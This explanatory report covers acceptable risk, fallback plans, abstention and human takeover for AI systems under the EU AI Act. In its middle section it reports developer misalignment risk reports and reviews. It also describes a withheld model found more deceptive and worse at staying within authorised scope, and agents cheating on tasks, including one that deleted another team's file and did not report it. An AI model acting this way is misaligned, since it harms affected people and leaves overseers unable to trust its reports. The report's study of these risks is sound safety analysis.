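The draft requires the criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two companies could follow it correctly and accept very different amounts of harm. Its use of the term "state of the art" narrows the choice somewhat, but the draft defines the term as generally accepted good practice rather than the safest available technique.

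prEN 18228 is still a draft and gives no presumption of conformity. National bodies collected comments on it at different times: SFS (2026), the Finnish standards association, until 9 July, and the German institute until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The last stage may be short. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the standards organisations now allow key AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive.

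### Four tests of "safe enough"

Neither the Act nor the draft standard contains a figure for acceptable risk, so the provider needs another way to decide when to stop reducing risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a city is considering driverless shuttles that would cause 0.4 deaths per 100 million kilometres, compared with 0.5 for careful human drivers. An extra sensor would reduce the shuttles' rate to 0.3.

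One test is whether the system is as good as a competent human, and the shuttles pass it without the sensor. This test is useful because it compares the system with what people would otherwise use, so rejecting a system that passes would lead to more deaths. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent human drivers" as its benchmark. But an average can hide a new danger. If the shuttles often fail to recognise wheelchairs, wheelchair users are worse off even though the overall risk has fallen. The city could address this by applying the test to each group of road users separately.

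Proving that the shuttles pass is harder. If the fleet drives 100 million kilometres in its lifetime, it has a 67% chance of never killing anyone, while careful human drivers would have a 61% chance. A record without deaths would therefore be almost no evidence of which is safer, so the city would have to rely on data from injuries, near misses and simulations.

British safety law has long required companies to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a sensor would cost €900,000 for an operator's whole fleet and prevent 0.1 deaths. If the city values preventing one death at €3 million, the benefit is €300,000, and an ordinary cost–benefit test would reject the sensor. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than five times the benefit, the limit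 is €1.5 million and the operator must buy it.

In 2010, the European Commission rejected this reasoning for medical devices, insisting that risks be reduced "as far as possible", regardless of economic considerations (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*). Companies allowed to consider costs have good reason to overestimate them. The bodies that certify devices replied that they no longer knew when companies could stop reducing risk, and some consultants told clients to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that companies will weigh costs anyway, and that it is better if they do so where others can check. They add that the permitted disproportion between costs and safety benefits can grow with the risk, which suits AI systems with a small chance of very serious harm.

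A fixed numerical limit is the same for every company, and nobody can bargain over it afterwards. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly risk of death above roughly one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, whatever it would cost to reduce. But a limit can block an improvement. If the city allowed only 0.1 deaths per 100 million kilometres, it would reject the shuttles and keep human drivers, who kill five times as many people. A defender of limits can reply that regulators should consider the alternatives when setting the limit, or use it only as a ceiling and require further reductions below it. This reply is weaker for fundamental rights, because it is hard to say what yearly probability of unlawful discrimination would be tolerable.

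Another test is whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Surgeons accept risks that would be unacceptable in a cosmetic, because the patient may die without the operation. The test also accounts for protective measures that would destroy the benefit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which would be less dangerous but useless if its maker reduced the power below the effective level. The test can also be stricter than the others. If the shuttles replaced trams that cause 0.05 deaths per 100 million kilometres, even the version with the sensor would probably fail.

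The usual complaint about weighing benefits against harms is that they fall on different people. A system that prevents twelve deaths and causes three saves a net nine lives, but the three may all belong to a group that gets nothing from it, and the provider may count the money it saves as a benefit. Medicine partly avoids this problem because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit and can refuse. A pedestrian in front of a shuttle has not agreed to the risk, so a provider that uses this test should at least show who benefits and who is harmed.

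The tests are easier to defend in combination: a ceiling on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, an ALARP duty below it, and a final check that the system is worth the remaining risk. Article 9 of the Act comes closest to the strict position on medical devices. Providers must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". In practice, the state of the art will often determine where they stop reducing risk, and commercial pressure can shift it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it accepts, with the stated aim of keeping up with OpenAI.

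### Acceptable is not the same as trustworthy

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) criticise the EU for treating "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk". Under the Commission's proposal, a system counted as trustworthy if it passed an assessment before sale, which in most cases its own developer carried out.

Laux and colleagues argue that acceptability is a judgement about a product at one moment, while trustworthiness has to be built up and maintained over time. Trustworthiness also depends on the institution that uses the product and on whether that institution answers for mistakes. The proposed AI Act defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people about whom a system makes decisions. Public attitudes can also differ from those of experts, so an algorithmic judge could meet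 every risk criterion and still discourage people from going to court. In one experiment that Laux and colleagues cite, US residents were less willing to take a case to court if the judge was an algorithm, even though they acknowledged that it might be quicker and cheaper.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more sympathetic reading. Hardly anyone can inspect an AI system, so people need signs that someone competent has done so. Risk management and the CE marking, which shows that a product conforms to EU law, provide these signs under the supervision of public authorities. On this view, the EU is using one idea as a practical substitute for the other rather than confusing the two.

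The final Act answers part of the criticism. Providers must monitor their systems after the sale, and people can complain to an authority and, for some decisions, demand an explanation. But providers still judge what is acceptable, which critics of Article 15 also object to.

### When there is no intended purpose

Hazard analysis under prEN 18228 starts from the intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same language model may write birthday poems, run a company's servers and answer questions about medicines, so its developer can't list the people it might harm or the ways it might do so.

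Developers of the most capable models therefore often start instead from a few catastrophic outcomes and argue that their models are unlikely to cause them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers *misalignment* (a model acting on aims that its developers didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this list is not exhaustive. The list omits everyday harms, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer.

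The misalignment part reads much like a safety case. It rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic's conclusion has become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating was "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

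METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to their training or the safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

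A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe because its capabilities are limited. The review supports the claim that these models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm but offers little evidence about whether they behave as intended. Safety that depends on limited capabilities is also lost as models improve, and Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its argument. On automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

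OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned intended behaviour more directly. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it kept to its authorised scope and the other whether it reported its own actions correctly.

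The case shows that a newer model can be worse at behaving as intended, and that a developer can treat this as a reason not to sell it. It also shows how much depends on the developer, since OpenAI wrote the tests, set the passing standard and decided how to respond to the results. The decision was about release, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI considered the model safe enough to use internally.

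The security company Gray Swan runs its own tests on many developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The agent did what the instruction literally required, but clearly not what was intended.

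GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences show that an agent can be capable without cheating often. But each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model with a low rate may still cheat often in one of them.

Risk depends on both how often an agent cheats and how much damage the cheating does, but the tracker's cheating rate also measures only the first. A model that cheats in 8% of runs by skipping a formatting check may be safer than one that deletes other people's files in 0.8% of runs. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about serious ones. That is a sensible reason for caution, though a cheating rate on ordinary tasks can't show how a model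 would behave when more is at stake.

A provider that builds a clinic's booking agent on a general-purpose model can assess risk more easily than the model's developer, because the agent has an intended purpose. The provider can list what the agent is able to delete, cancel or send, estimate the harm each action could cause, and test those cases. If the agent cheated in 0.8% of 500 monthly bookings, the clinic could check all four to see whether the errors were minor, such as a misspelt name, or serious, such as a cancelled biopsy.

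## Fallback plans

The expert group's two examples of a fallback plan are switching to a rule-based procedure and asking a human operator before continuing. Both describe the switch itself, but a plan also has to cover what happens before and after it.

Suppose the clinic buys the camera with warmer colours and the skin-cancer system starts to miss melanomas. A complete plan has five steps:

1. **Notice the problem.** Software compares the colours of new photographs with those in the original test and finds a shift.
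2. **Decide whether to act.** The clinic's rule might be to stop automatic all-clears when more than 5% of an hour's photographs look unusual.
3. **Hand over.** A dermatologist receives the photographs and the reason for the switch.
4. **Reach a safe state**, a condition in which the system can stay without causing unacceptable harm. Here, no patient gets an all-clear from the system alone.
5. **Recover.** The company tests the system with the new camera, and the clinic recalls patients whom the system cleared before anyone noticed the problem.

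PANELFIT's *Checklist* adapts the expert group's questions for organisations that process personal data. It covers tests of the fallback plan and the thresholds that trigger it, but has no item on recovery, the only step that helps patients who have already gone home.

The first four steps together must take less time than the fault takes to cause harm. If a robot arm can reach a worker in 0.5 seconds, a plan that takes 0.1 seconds to detect the worker, 0.05 seconds to decide and 0.3 seconds to brake leaves a margin of 0.05 seconds. No human operator could take part in this plan, while a mole check can usually wait a few days, so the clinic's plan can rely on a person.

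### Stopping, continuing and slowing down

Engineers classify fallback plans by how much of the system's function survives the fault.

| Type | After a fault, the system | Suitable when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Stops or moves to a safe state | Stopping harms nobody | A robot arm loses power when someone interrupts a light curtain |
| Fail-operational | Keeps its full function | Stopping is itself dangerous | An airliner's flight controls keep working after one computer fails |
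| Graceful degradation | Continues with reduced function | Part of the function is enough for a while | A driverless car with a broken sensor drives slowly to the next exit |

The suitable type of fallback can change with time, because stopping to ask a human before continuing is safe only while waiting is harmless. A clinic can switch off its skin-cancer system for an afternoon, but if it has cut its dermatologist's hours and the system stays off for three months, melanomas will grow in the meantime.

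The expert group's rule-based procedure is often a form of graceful degradation. If a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency fails, the control room can still answer every call, but in order of arrival.

A system needs spare components to keep its full function after a component fails. Comparing two computers' outputs can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. Adding a third lets the two working computers outvote a faulty one. If each of the three fails independently on one flight in 1,000, at least two fail on the same flight about three times in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects every computer, all three fail together on one flight in 10,000, more than 30 times as often.

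Running three copies of the same neural network protects a clinic if a chip breaks, but all three copies will misread the same mole. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter, notes that a model's mistakes are usually not random, unlike the failures engineers expect from a steel axle. A provider that relies on redundancy, which Article 15 mentions as one way to achieve robustness, therefore needs a backup that works differently from the main system.

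### Declining to answer

*Abstention* means that a system declines to answer or act, usually because its confidence is low. Two figures describe how well it works:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error among answered cases = wrong answers / cases answered

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Its developer then lets it abstain on the 200 questions where its confidence is lowest, which include 70 of the errors. Coverage is now 80%, and the error rate on answered questions falls from 10% to 3.75% (30 of 800). If the system's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were correct, those 200 questions would include only about 20 of the errors, and the error rate would stay at about 10%.

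The provider should also report what happens to the cases it passes on. Suppose 10,000 moles include 20 melanomas, and the skin-cancer system passes 1,000 moles, including 8 of the melanomas, to a doctor without classifying them. It detects 11 of the other 12, a recall of 92% on the cases it answers. If the doctor finds 6 of the 8, the clinic as a whole finds 17 of 20, or 85%. A company that advertises only the 92% gets a higher figure by leaving out the hard cases that the system passed to the doctor.

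The right threshold for abstention depends on the cost of a handover and on how good the human is. If p is the system's chance of being wrong, h is the human's, L is the cost of a wrong answer and c is the cost of a handover, then handing over is worthwhile when:

(p − h) × L > c

If an error loses €200 and a review costs €5, every case with an error risk above 2.5% should go to a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer is wrong 4% of the time, the threshold rises to 6.5%. The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated.

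Conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers instead of one, offers another way to choose the threshold. The developer takes, for example, 999 photographs that played no part in training and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. High scores mean that the model found the correct answer unlikely. To limit errors to a share α, the developer sorts the n scores and takes the one in position k:

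k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 cases and an error level of 10%, k is 1,000 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system's set for a new mole includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. For a mole with a 5% melanoma risk, the system would give "benign" alone. For one with a 30% risk, it would give "benign or melanoma" and pass the case to a doctor.

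The method works because a new mole's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the 999 old ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the set includes the correct answer. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model, which can be very poor, but it does require that new cases resemble the old ones, so it no longer holds when the clinic changes its camera. Software might detect the change from a rise in two-answer sets, but if the new camera makes the model confidently wrong, there will be fewer of them.

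The 10% error level applies to all the sets, so the error rate can be higher among the cases that the system answers alone. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new moles get a set with both answers. Those sets can't be wrong, so all of the roughly 100 errors fall among the other 600 moles, which is an error rate of about 17%.

The system could also meet the guarantee while excluding the correct answer for every melanoma, because 999 photographs at the clinic's base rate would include only about two melanomas. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate cutoff for melanomas. With 99 known melanomas, this cutoff would be the 90th smallest of their scores.

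### A simple controller behind a learned one

An AI that controls a machine often can't decline to act. A moving vehicle, for example, needs a command several times a second. A common solution is to pair the learned controller with a much simpler one that engineers can fully analyse. Lui Sha described this design, known as Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The learned controller is normally in control. A monitor checks each command before the machine carries it out, and switches to the simple controller if the command would lead to a situation the simple controller could not make safe.

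Consider a warehouse robot whose backup can only brake. The monitor allows a speed v only if the robot could travel for one more control cycle and still stop before an obstacle at distance d:

v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

Here t is the length of a cycle and b is the braking rate. Suppose the obstacle is 1.5 metres away, a cycle takes 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. At 2.5 metres per second it would need about 1.8 metres, so the backup brakes instead. The monitor has to act early, because at these speeds the backup could no longer prevent a collision from half a metre away.

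For this robot, engineers can prove that no command from the neural network will cause a collision with a stationary obstacle. Such a proof gives much stronger assurance than a good test record. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also treats testing alone as insufficient for assurance.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet floor where the robot brakes half as hard, it needs 2.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so it hits the obstacle even though the monitor worked perfectly. If the distance comes from another neural network that interprets camera images, the safety of the design again depends on a learned component. The design also needs a simple, safe backup, which many tasks don't have. For example, no short program can take over from a language model halfway through a letter to a patient.

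### Minimal-risk manoeuvres

Automated driving has the most detailed legal rules for fallback. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorway-type roads, at up to 130 km/h, with a driver in the seat. In the version that entered into force in January 2023, a car that detects a failure must immediately prompt the driver to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime and must escalate the prompt within four seconds.

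If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. If the failure is severe, it can start the manoeuvre at once. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, and change lanes to get there if it can. The system then switches itself off, and the driver can use it again only after restarting the engine.

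At 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down during the ten-second warning covers about 360 metres before it starts braking and another 160 while braking. The whole procedure takes 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. Even a fallback plan that ends with a stop therefore requires the car to remain able to drive for that long after the fault.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver, who is its fallback, is awake. The car may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or head movements, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over. The driver then has ten seconds to respond, so a car could drive for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres, between the last sign that the driver was awake and the start of the manoeuvre.

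Driverless vehicles must reach a safe state on their own. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines their *minimal risk condition* as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre proposed by a stationary vehicle but may not drive the vehicle. After an emergency stop, the operator can ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

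The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for cars that park themselves. They must go directly to the minimal risk condition if they recognise damage or misuse, but a brief error in their estimated position does not justify this on its own. Unnecessary stops also cause problems, because a car that halts on a ramp blocks the one behind it.

A worldwide regulation for driverless vehicles is nearly complete. UN News (2026) reported its approval in June, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance, the vehicle should stop completely with its parking brake on, but may do so in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space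 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

The places where an automated vehicle might stop after a fault are far from equally safe. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford (Stanford CIS, 2022) therefore distinguishes the condition a vehicle can attain from the condition people should expect of it. A car that can't change lanes after a fault can only stop in its own lane. If the law required only what a car can attain, a manufacturer could make compliance easier by building a less capable fallback. The expected condition depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not on the limits of the automated driving system.

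China's new mandatory standard sets a minimum expectation for cars with a human fallback. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard requires the car to aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic, and accepts a stop in the lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The draft UN rules are weaker on reporting. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, points out that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that stopped in an unsafe place, because the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. Authorities would therefore learn when a vehicle failed to stop, but not when it stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

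Moving to a safer place can also be the wrong decision. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Its software had misjudged the collision, so the taxi carried out its safety manoeuvre when it should have stayed still.

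### Undo and checkpoints

Stopping a software agent partway through a task may leave the work in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Suppose a clinic's booking agent is moving 40 appointments to another day and halts after 17. Some patients now have two appointments and others have none. The safe state is a consistent appointment book, and reaching it may require undoing the 17 changes.

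The cleanest method is a *transaction*, in which the database makes all 40 changes together or none of them. Longer jobs need *checkpoints*, which are saved copies the agent can return to. Each save takes time, but the longer the agent waits between saves, the more work it may have to repeat after a failure. If a save takes C minutes and failures occur every M minutes on average, the best interval between saves is roughly √(2 × C × M) minutes, an approximation John Young published in 1974. With one-minute saves and a failure every 200 minutes, that is 20 minutes.

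Young's formula assumes that the system detects a failure immediately. An agent that misreads a date at 10 a.m. may save the error in every checkpoint until someone finds it at 3 p.m. The clinic then needs a copy from before 10 a.m., but restoring it would also erase five hours of correct bookings by the receptionist. With a log of the agent's changes, staff can reverse only those changes.

Keeping deleted files recoverable also takes up storage. In the Gray Swan test where an agent freed up space by deleting another team's file, a recoverable copy in the same store would have taken up the space the agent was supposed to free. Other actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. The software can hold these for a few minutes or require a person's approval, which is the expert group's second example. If only 20 of an agent's 500 daily actions are irreversible, a receptionist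 can review all 20 properly. If she had to approve all 500, she would probably start approving them without checking.

### How much a fallback leaves unhandled

Suppose a system processes 100,000 cases a day and fails on 1% of them. A monitor catches 90% of the failures but also flags 2% of the good cases, and the fallback succeeds 95% of the time. If N is the number of cases, f the failure rate, d the share of failures detected, a the false alarm rate and s the fallback's success rate, then:

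handovers = N × (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

unhandled failures = N × f × (1 − d × s)

Of the 1,000 failures, the monitor misses 100 and passes on 900, and the fallback fails on 45 of those. That leaves 145 unhandled failures a day instead of 1,000. The monitor also flags 1,980 good cases, so it makes 2,880 handovers, more than two-thirds of them false alarms. If the fallback also gets 5% of those good cases wrong, it adds 99 errors, for a total of 244.

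If a change in the environment raises the failure rate to 10%, the same formulas give 10,800 handovers and 1,450 unhandled failures, provided the fallback has capacity for all the handovers. At six minutes per case, handling that many in a day requires 135 people working eight hours each, compared with 36 on an ordinary day.

If staff can handle only 3,000 cases a day and take them in order of arrival, they will review about 2,500 of the 10,000 failures and fix 2,375. At the end of the day, 7,625 remain, more than 50 times as many as on an ordinary day, although the failure rate has risen only tenfold. About 6,500 of these are still in the queue. These queued failures do no harm if the system withholds its answers and the people affected can wait, so a provider should decide in advance whether to release or withhold answers when the queue is full.

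### Does a human fallback make a system safe?

Providers often present a person who can take over as the reason their system is safe. That argument depends on five premises:

1. Someone or something notices the fault.
2. The person has time to act.
3. The person understands the situation.
4. The person handles it better than the system would.
5. The person is available.

The first premise is weakest when the system is wrong but shows no sign of it, as when a language model gives a false answer without hedging or an agent finishes normally after changing the wrong record. It may also fail if the person has to notice the problem. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that the operator was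 looking at a phone until about a second before the crash.

Time is less of a problem for administrative decisions. PANELFIT notes that EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, such as a refusal of credit, and to obtain human intervention. A reviewer can take a week over such a case. Microsoft's design guidance recommends telling users about a handover early enough for them to react, which is harder in a car than for a credit application.

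In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. This suggests that the ten seconds in the UN regulation are ample for a typical driver. However, when Eriksson and Stanton (2017) gave 26 people in a simulator as much time as they wanted, takeovers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The slowest drivers would have missed the ten-second limit, although some of them might have been faster in an emergency.

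A person can take control from an automated system before they understand the situation. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew had more than four minutes to respond, but one pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recognise the stall despite repeated warnings, and all 228 people on board died in the crash.

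The fourth premise has better support. *Planning for Mistakes* argues that people often handle unfamiliar cases much better than models do, because they can use common sense, while a model has only patterns from its training data. A driver who has never seen a cow on a motorway still knows to brake. The advantage is smaller when the case itself is hard, as with melanomas that look like ordinary moles to both doctors and models.

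People can also lose the skill that makes them a good fallback. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. If the AI caused the decline, a test of the doctors' skill before its introduction would overestimate how well they could replace it a year later.

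### The San Francisco power cut

The fifth premise failed on a large scale on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo driverless taxis stopped during rides and disrupted traffic. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

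Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that the outage produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. As the outage continued, Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

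The cars were doing what the expert group recommends by asking a human operator before continuing. This works when requests are rare and unrelated, but a power cut causes the whole fleet to send requests at once.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question every five hours to a staff of 20, who each take a minute to answer one. The staff receive 200 questions an hour and can answer 1,200. During a power cut, each car sends a question after every 20 minutes of driving, which would total 3,000 an hour if all the cars kept moving. But waiting cars don't send more questions, so the queue stops growing when only 400 cars are moving, because they send 1,200 questions an hour. The other 600 stand still, each for about half an hour.

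A stationary car is in a minimal risk condition under the EU definition because it has stopped and is less likely to crash, but hundreds of stationary cars can still prevent an ambulance from reaching a patient. Stanford CIS observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. This is difficult if remote assistance handles each vehicle separately.

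### Replies to the objections

Defenders of human fallback can answer that these failures come from bad design, not from the idea of relying on a person. The person doesn't have to rescue the system within seconds if the machine can first reach a safe state by itself, as the UN regulation requires when a driver doesn't respond. This addresses the problems of time and understanding well, since a remote operator can study a stationary car for several minutes. But it makes the availability of people more important, because every stopped car stays in the road until someone deals with it.

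Another answer is that a system should need less help when many copies are in trouble. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the outage, it said it was giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some human checks when conditions are unusual for the car. The 7,000 crossings are evidence that the cars can manage without help, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because Waymo doesn't say how many crossings followed a human confirmation.

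A human fallback only has to make a system safer, not perfectly safe. In the worked example, it prevents 855 of 1,000 failures a day. However, a company may remove other protections because a person is present. Uber, for example, disabled the car manufacturer's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving and relied on the operator to intervene. A system with a human fallback should therefore be compared with the one the company would have built if it had known that nobody would be watching.

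A provider can find out much of this before an emergency by switching the AI off for an hour on a busy day and measuring how the staff cope. It can also limit how much help the system may need at once. In the example with 1,000 cars, 300 cars would send at most 900 requests an hour during a power cut, which 20 people could answer. A taxi company could therefore send the other 700 to park as soon as the power fails, while the streets are still clear enough to drive.

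## Assessment in practice

A requirement such as "the system shall flag at least 90% of melanomas" achieves little until someone checks whether the system meets it. For most AI systems, the provider's own staff do this. The evidence can range from only a completed questionnaire to test results that an outsider can reproduce.

### The Assessment List

AI HLEG, the expert group behind the 2019 guidelines, wrote *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire for organisations to check their own systems. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page.

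The robustness questions come under four headings: security, general safety, accuracy, and a combined heading for reliability, fallback plans and reproducibility. A few are open-ended, such as "How exposed is the AI system to cyber-attacks?" Most can be answered yes or no, such as "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" (Pentesting a system means trying to break into it as a hacker would.) Another question covers "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors of any origin. Because accuracy may be the wrong metric, a footnote suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives as well.

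A completed list shows that someone answered the questions, but not that the answers are true or the system is good enough. The skin-cancer company could honestly say that it had red-teamed its system even if every attack had succeeded. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the criticism that the list has no assessment criterion and leaves businesses to assess themselves. The members of AI HLEG state that they "do not offer any guarantee" that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

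An online version turns the answers into a chart with a score for each requirement, plus a list of recommendations. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) points out that users can't see how much each question contributes to the scores. Users also rate their own system at the end of each section, from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"), so two companies with identical systems could get different charts if one is more self-critical.

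### What happened when people used the list

Published studies of the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) are mostly small case studies in which developers assess their own project. Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, applied the list to three pilot projects in health care for older people, with one project leader answering for each. Technical robustness and safety got the worst result of the seven requirements, yet it drew five recommendations, all for one project, compared with 43 for fairness across all three.

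*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports a similar result for a factory voice assistant. The assessment tool produced no recommendations for the two requirements with the lowest scores, so a low score does not reliably mean that the tool will produce recommendations.

The list can also lead to very small changes. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes a system that estimates people's age from dental X-rays. The system scored lowest on human agency and oversight, and its developers added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. They decided that five of the seven requirements, including robustness, needed no further changes.

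*Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports how ten developers and data scientists on a Parkinson's disease project rated the importance of the list's topics as low, medium or high. Accuracy and fallback planning were among the topics rated highest. Resilience to attack averaged about "medium", and general safety fell between "low" and "medium", which is surprising for a medical project. The ratings reflect one team's priorities, and Saad and colleagues say their study doesn't validate the list.

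The list works better as a starting point for discussion. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) found most of it applicable to a driver-assistance system, but asked for versions adapted to different fields and development stages, with fewer repeated questions. *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2023) concluded from a large neuroscience project that such assessments can reveal problems but work best alongside other methods. None of these studies compared projects that used the list with similar projects that didn't, so they can't show whether using it makes systems more robust.

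### The legal routes

The Assessment List is voluntary, but the AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a *conformity assessment* before it goes on the market. This procedure shows whether the system meets the legal requirements. Who carries it out depends on the type of system.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit scoring | The provider |
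| Biometric systems, such as remote identification by face | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied cited standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Covered by product law, such as the skin-cancer system | Whoever the product law requires, which for this device is a notified body |

A *notified body* is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. It is often a private testing company, and the provider pays its fees.

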